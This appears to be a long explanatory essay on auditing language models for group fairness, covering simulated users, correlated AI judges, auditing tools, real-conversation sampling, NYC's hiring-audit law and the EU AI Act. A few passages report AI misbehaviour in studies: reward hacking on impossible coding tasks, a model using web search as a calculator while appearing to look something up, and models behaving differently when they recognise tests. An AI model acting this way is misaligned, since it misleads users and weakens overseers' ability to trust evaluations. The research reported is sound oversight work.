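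In their first experiment, the researchers used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that was weak in chemistry. Their automated auditor retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict where the next failure would be. It found the weakness much more often than fixed plans, such as sampling evenly from the known subjects and levels, which often missed it and passed the model. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases. When the simulated model had no weakness, no method produced a false alarm.

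The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. The auditor worked only from the text and learned to concentrate on the categories where agreement was lowest. Because the categories grouped information rather than patients, the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a group of people the system serves badly.

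The guarantee also assumes that requests come from real use. If a language model writes them, the result applies to users as that model simulates them. The grades must be correct too, because a good answer wrongly marked as a failure increases the auditor's money as much as a real failure does.

### Simulated users and real ones

The drafting model partly determines which situations the test cases cover, and a situation that none of them covers can't affect the score. In Fogliato and colleagues' preliminary trials, some models, including Grok-4.3, proposed few patterns of bad behaviour in the first step and covered the concept narrowly.

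AI-generated tests are also likely to omit features of dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favored standard English when continuing text in African American English. Like Pan and colleagues, it cites evidence that computer-generated dialect understates the problems real speakers face. But Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) generally rated model-written continuations as equal to or better than the human originals, including on whether they sounded like something a Black American might say. Both findings could be true, because text can sound authentic without containing the constructions that cause errors.

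The best evidence on simulated users comes from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*. They gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, to complete with an AI agent. They then compared the agent's success with its success when a language model played the customer. The agent was GPT-4o, which is now old. These are the results for the American participants:

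| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The last column is the average distance between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users on tasks of the same difficulty. Chance accounts for part of this distance, but it explains little of the difference between the two dialect groups because they were of similar size. The gap in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The gap is less certain for the oldest speakers of African American English because there were only 22 of them. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically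 significant.

The simulated customer had no age or dialect, so a test using only simulation would have found no gap. The simulated customer also used polite words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of its turns, compared with 20% for people. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated users but only 25% with real ones. Most of the other failures with real users happened because people misunderstood their instructions or followed only some of them. A company that relied on simulation might never learn that its agent handles ordinary confusion badly.

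Telling the simulated user to be, for example, an older Black woman from Georgia may not solve the problem. Seshadri and colleagues cite research in which instructions like this often failed to make a model's answers more like the group's, or made the model rely on harmful stereotypes. Telling the simulated user to be less polite did narrow the difference for some groups, but auditors can only make such corrections if they have real conversations to compare with.

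### Judges with the same blind spots

A second AI judge is less useful as a check on the first if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, which weakens panels of judges.

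Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 29% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 8% of the false claims, but with a correlation of 0.25, both would accept about 14%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a similar result for pairs drawn from 15 open models, which had a correlation of 0.25 and agreed wrongly on 13.3% of false claims. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of scoring model tended to err in the same places, and agreed with each other more than with the human raters. When judges disagree, as they did about deception, the auditor at least knows there is a problem, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right.

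The worst case for comparisons between groups is a judge whose accuracy depends on the group. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the time for everyone, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly fails 5% of good conversations in standard English and 15% in a dialect. The measured failure rates will be 14.5% and 23.5%, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors. If the chatbot really did fail more often in the dialect, a judge that missed more failures in that dialect could hide the gap.

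Some evidence suggests that judges do differ like this. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that judge models comparing two texts in the same language did consistently better in European languages than in African ones, especially on cultural subjects. When the two texts were in different languages, the judges tended to favour the more widely used language. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score responses during training, matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for African American English than for mainstream English. Judges that follow a written rubric are not the same as reward models, so the figure may not apply to them.

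People should therefore check a sample of the judge's grades separately for each group. One overall figure for how well the judge agrees with human raters isn't enough. In OpenAI's name study, the judge matched human ratings much better on gender than on race.

### What the auditing model is told

Some tools give a single model control of the whole conversation. In Anthropic's Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the surroundings while it tries to provoke a given behaviour. Judges then score the behaviour from 1 to 10. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores depend on the background material the auditor model receives. They ran 20 audits for most combinations of models and material.

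The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, giving the auditor real software code as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, giving it records of Grok's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase also appeared when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, so it probably learned what to try but little about Grok in particular. The increase disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and neither the code nor the records had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied.

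These scores all come from the same model, Grok 4.5, so they partly measure how skilfully the auditor provoked it. That is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether a failure can happen, but it makes the scores a poor basis for comparing groups. An auditor with detailed notes on one group and a single sentence about another could produce a gap in scores just because of that difference in notes.

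### Sampling real conversations

Auditors can use real conversations instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers cut off a past ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the results to forecast how the new model will behave, and compare the forecasts with its actual behaviour after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

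Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. In 13 cases across several releases, the rate of some type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often the model would use web search as a calculator while appearing to look something up. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the method did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor.

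Real conversations also don't look like tests, so a model is less likely to change its behaviour. A model asked to spot evaluations flagged about 5% of both the real and the resampled conversations, but at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test.

The method carries a privacy risk, and reducing that risk makes it less useful for comparing groups. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People with sensitive questions may well be more likely to use temporary chats or refuse permission. Removing identifying information can also remove clues to users' age, ethnicity or disability. The published results are broken down by type of misbehaviour, not by group.

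Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, has a similar conflict. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), one model extracts features such as topic and language from each chat, and the system then groups similar chats and summarises them. To protect privacy, it discards small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, and this step is most likely to remove small groups of users. *CLIOPATRA* also presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output despite these protections.

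Outsiders usually can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on it were off by a factor of about three on average for recent models. They were much worse for misbehaviour involving tool use or long tasks, which the old chats rarely include. The volunteers probably also differ from today's users, and the study didn't check its forecasts by group.

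Recruiting people is slower than either method, but it avoids the problem of missing labels because participants can state their own group and consent to its use. Seshadri and colleagues' American study needed about 220 people for up to 40 minutes each, or roughly 140 hours in total. That was enough to find an 11-point gap between dialects, which the simulation could not show, but the study tested only one agent on one kind of task.

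## Auditing each use instead of the whole model

A company that uses a language model to screen job applications can answer most of the questions that make a general-purpose model hard to audit. Its applicants are the target population. A mistake is rejecting a qualified applicant or advancing an unqualified one, and the company is responsible for both kinds. Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 100 for 180 groups takes about 54,000 cases for one task, compared with 3.6 million for 66 tasks. An obvious reply to the impossibility argument is therefore to audit each use and make no general claim about the model. How well this works depends on whether every use has an owner who can audit it, and on what happens when many uses share one model.

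### Three layers of audit

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, agree that auditors should examine uses, but argue that this isn't enough. They propose audits at three levels. The hiring questions in this table are invented:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Question about a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Does the provider say whether customers may use the model for hiring? |
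| Model | The model's abilities and limits before anyone adapts it | Does the model misread non-standard English more often? |
| Application | The purpose and effects of one product | Does this employer's system reject more of the qualified applicants who write that way? |

Each audit supplies information for the others. If the model audit finds a weakness with dialect, the application auditor knows to test for it. The provider can then learn from the employer's records what went wrong in practice.

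Audits for discrimination belong mainly in the application layer, because what counts as unjust depends on context and differs between jurisdictions. For the model layer, Mökander and colleagues suggest auditing four other properties: performance, robustness to unusual inputs, truthfulness, and how well the model protects personal information in its training data. They also want auditors to look for gaps and biases in the training data.

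The main reason to audit upstream is that deployers can't fix every error they find. A customer of a company audited in Gender Shades could have measured the errors on darker-skinned women, but only the company could retrain the model.

The paper recommends making governance and model audits obligatory for all providers of language models, while auditors would use application audits "more selectively". This fits badly with its claim that auditors can best assess discrimination at the application layer. A provider could pass both compulsory audits without anyone having compared how its customers' systems treat different groups.

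The proposal also leaves open who would conduct the audits. Private auditors depend on good relationships with the companies that pay them, which creates a risk of collusion. A government agency would be more independent but might be slow.

### What providers and deployers should each do

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) don't ask providers to remove bias from a model before release, partly because researchers don't yet know how bias in a base model carries over into the products built on it. Removing bias can also make a model less useful. If developers alter a model so that it never produces racist language, it may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

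Providers would instead study how their training decisions affect fairness later on, or release enough information for outsiders to do so. They would also disclose which companies use their models and for what. Deployers would report which social groups their users belong to, how the system personalises its answers and what people use it for. They would also test the system before and after release.

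Records of group membership can put people such as non-citizens at risk, so Raman and colleagues want companies to collect as little of this data as possible, keep it separate from other data and, where necessary, show it only to auditors and public agencies.

They also recommend combining several kinds of test, because each misses something. Reports from users reveal serious incidents, but people often don't notice harm spread thinly over many cases. A job applicant sees only their own rejection, so finding a pattern requires auditing all the decisions.

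The duties concern only information. Raman and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the gap between groups because the right limit depends on the use, and they accept that disclosure doesn't guarantee action. A deployer could meet every duty and keep using a system that serves one group badly. Lawmakers would still have to decide which gaps are unacceptable for each use.

### New York City's hiring law

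New York City has required audits of one use of automated tools, hiring and promotion, since July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using these tools without a bias audit from the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. They must give this notice at least ten business days ahead, according to Langley (2026) in *NYC Local Law 144*.

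The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of the group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. Suppose a tool screens 2,000 applicants:

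| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 240 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 600 | 228 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 400 | 144 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 375 | 105 | 28% | 0.70 |
| Native American women | 25 | 5 | 20% | 0.50 |

Women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.88 compared with men, and Black applicants have a ratio of 0.82 compared with white applicants. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Both ratios are above that level, but the ratio for Black women is well below it.

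The city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met its duty to audit, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws. By contrast, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois's human rights law has since January 2026 prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions.

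The impact ratio is also not an error rate because, like demographic parity, it doesn't measure whether the tool selected the right people. Because it compares selection rates instead of rejection rates, it can make a large difference look small. If a tool rejects 1% of men and 10% of women, it selects 99% of men and 90% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.91.

The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then explain why and give the group's size and selection rate. In the example, the 25 Native American women are 1.25% of the applicants. Leaving them out is defensible because, with so few people, their true selection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%.

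But a group's share of the data is a poor measure of how reliable its figures are. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 falls below the limit, although its selection rate would have a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. A group of 10 among 500 applicants doesn't fall below the limit, even though its ratio would be very unreliable. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share.

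### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The definition makes that decision easy. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law doesn't cover a recruiter who gives a score the same weight as several other factors. Raman and colleagues criticise this exemption because research shows that human oversight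 often fails to prevent bias. For example, the doctors who reviewed the health software's scores corrected only a little of its bias.

The latest official review is a December 2025 audit of the DCWP by the New York State Comptroller, which covers the law's first two years and calls enforcement "ineffective". The DCWP had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the DCWP.

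The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an early interest in algorithmic decisions.

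The law's record is discouraging because hiring should be easy to audit. Employers have a list of applicants, a yes-or-no outcome and a formula set by the city. The difficulties so far have come from a narrow definition and weak enforcement, not from the statistics. Employers can audit this use, but that hasn't ensured that they carry out the audits.

### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act separates models from uses. It imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and access to education. Their providers must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. An early draft required the data to be "free of errors and complete". According to Raman and colleagues, the final version requires this only "to the best extent possible" and requires the data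 to be "sufficiently representative", which is hard to judge without knowing the context.

The Act also addresses the privacy conflict faced by the company teams described earlier. Providers of high-risk systems may use data on people's ethnicity or health to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

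Rules for general-purpose models are lighter. Providers must document the model and give information to companies that build on it. The documentation must describe how providers looked for biases in the training data, where applicable, but it doesn't have to include error rates by group. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Raman and colleagues observe that the accompanying code of practice prioritizes serious incidents over the combined effect of many biased outputs.

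The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for most high-risk uses were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that start, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. It also proposed letting deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, use sensitive data to look for bias.

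That last proposal matters for auditing individual uses. The permission in the 2024 text covers providers of high-risk systems, but often only the employer or bank using the system has records of the people it affects.

### Deployers who can't audit

Many deployers have too few cases to measure error rates by group. Suppose an employer gets 300 applications a year, 30 of them from some group. If the tool's error rate for that group is 10%, the employer would need about 384 cases from the group to measure the rate to within 3 percentage points, which would take nearly 13 years to collect. By then the employer would probably have changed the tool many times, and each change could make the earlier results out of date.

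New York's rules let employers pool their records for an audit, provided that any employer relying on it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives larger samples, but a tool that treats two groups equally across fifty companies can still treat them unequally at one of them, just as the bank's lending rule did at a branch with unusual customers.

Deployers may also lack the skill to run an audit or the access needed to explain its results. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in a chain of suppliers typically sees only the part it manages. An employer might find that its system rejects too many older applicants but be unable to tell whether the model, a filter or its own instructions caused this.

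Putting the whole burden on deployers would also favour large companies, which can afford more testing. Raman and colleagues suggest adjusting the duties to a company's resources and to the potential harm. They would judge the harm by how severe it is, how many people it could affect, who those people are and whether they can avoid the system. A small clinic might then face fewer requirements than a hospital chain, though its patients would have less protection.

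### Private chats

Someone at home who asks ChatGPT about chest pain is using the model for medical advice, but no hospital or employer has chosen that use. The user isn't a deployer under the AI Act either, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

Raman and colleagues count a company that builds a model into a product for users as a deployer, so OpenAI is both provider and deployer of ChatGPT. That makes OpenAI responsible for private chats. But ChatGPT has nearly as many uses as the model itself, so an audit of "ChatGPT as an application" would have the same undefined target population as an audit of the model.

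OpenAI could still divide the product into uses and audit the important ones separately. For health questions, it could recruit people of different ages, ethnicities and levels of English, and have doctors grade the answers. It could start with the 66 tasks from its name study, but someone would have to decide which of the many other requests were serious enough to audit.

Some professional uses are just as hard to audit. A landlord with one flat who asks a chatbot to choose among twelve applicants is probably a deployer legally. But no landlord will commission an audit for one decision, and twelve applicants are too few to reveal a gap between groups. Only the chatbot's provider sees enough of these requests to look for a pattern.

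### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Even if every use had a competent auditor, separate audits could miss harm that arises when systems interact. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) that systems can each be fair but unfair in combination. Their definition of fairness requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar in the ways that matter for its task.

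Competing advertisements are a simple case. Suppose an employer's software bids to show a job advert to half of qualified parents and half of qualified people without children. A grocery delivery service bids for 80% of parents and 20% of other people, which is reasonable because parents are more likely to want deliveries. The service pays more, so it wins whenever both bid for the same person. If the two sets of bids are independent within each group, the job advert reaches 50% × 20% = 10% of qualified parents and 50% × 80% = 40% of qualified people without children. An audit of the employer's bidding would find no gap, and the grocery service has no reason to test who sees job adverts.

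Errors in one part of a product can also cause errors in another. Suppose a telephone service converts speech to text and passes the transcript to a language model. The model fails on 2% of correct transcripts and 80% of faulty ones. If 5% of transcripts are faulty for one group and 15% for another, the service fails 5.9% of the time for the first group and 13.7% for the second. An auditor who tested the language model on typed questions would report a 2% failure rate for both groups.

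Neumann and Singh call such chains of effects cascades. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's software classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the chatbot's language model alone wouldn't reveal this, because the model only writes a reply after the other software has made its decision.

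An audit of the finished product would detect the result but might not explain it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to examine the connections between components as well as the model and the product. This would help with a chain inside one product, but less with the two advertisers, which share an audience but no supplier.

### The same flaw in many uses

Separate audits can also understate a harm when many deployers use the same model. Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from a group. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, a qualified member of the group who applies to all five employers has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If all five tools use one model that rejects the same people each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's audit would show a 20% wrongful rejection rate in both cases.

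Raman and colleagues warn that people could face such repeated disadvantages in employment, education and housing. This is a strong reason for providers to disclose who uses their models, because an auditor who knows that the five employers share a provider can check whether they reject the same people. One advantage of sharing a provider is that a correction it makes can help applicants at all five companies at once.

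### Suites of tests for different uses

Deployers need a way to choose a model before they have their own results. Leaderboards rank models by a single score, which makes them a bad guide to fairness because a model can improve on one kind of harm while getting worse on another. *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* (Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky, 2024) proposes collections of tests for particular tasks, with each result reported separately.

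They give the example of software that writes captions for photographs. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it is useful social information. Some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing it at all. Suppose one model always states a gender and is right 95% of the time, and another never states one. On a test of accurate guesses, the first model scores 95% and the second scores 0%. On a test of avoiding guesses, the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%. Their averages, 47.5% and 50%, look almost the same and don't help anyone choose between them.

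The best model can also depend on the law. A university that uses a language model to award scholarships may need one that ignores race or one that considers it, depending on the scholarship's purpose and the rules that apply. A suite can show how each model behaves, but the university has to decide which behaviour it wants.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing test suites often consist of whatever tests were convenient. Many also use multiple-choice questions to assess a model's writing, although its answers don't reliably predict what it writes. Better suites would mainly help deployers who lack the skill to design tests. They would not replace an audit, because a university's applicants may differ from the people represented in any public test.

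### Small models built for one task

A deployer could avoid many of these problems by using a model built for a single task. Its inputs and outputs are known, other companies' customers don't affect how it works, and the deployer can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Small models also tend to have lower capacity, which made them easier to audit in the earlier experiments on manipulation. Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can properly test only systems with defined applications, which also favours single-task models.

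But a model with a narrow task can still be unfair. The software in Gender Shades had one task, as did the health software that underestimated Black patients' needs. The narrow task made the bias easier to find in both cases, but outsiders still had to look for it. Raman and colleagues add that even a simple statistical model can discriminate severely in lending or hiring.

A small, specialised model may also work worse than a general one. Mökander and colleagues point out that large language models need fewer labelled examples for a new task than older systems did, and labelled examples are scarcest for small groups. Suppose a specialised model fails for 8% of everyone, while a general one fails for 2% of most people and 4% of one group. The specialised model has no gap between groups, but it fails twice as often for that one group. Deployers should therefore compare error rates as well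 as gaps.

Deployers who need a general model's abilities can compromise by giving it fixed instructions, restricting it to one kind of input and a short list of outputs, and auditing the complete system on the people it will serve. A hospital could do this with software that sorts patients' messages by urgency, testing it on past messages that nurses have already graded. The audit would cover only that hospital's use of the model, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever the provider changed the model.
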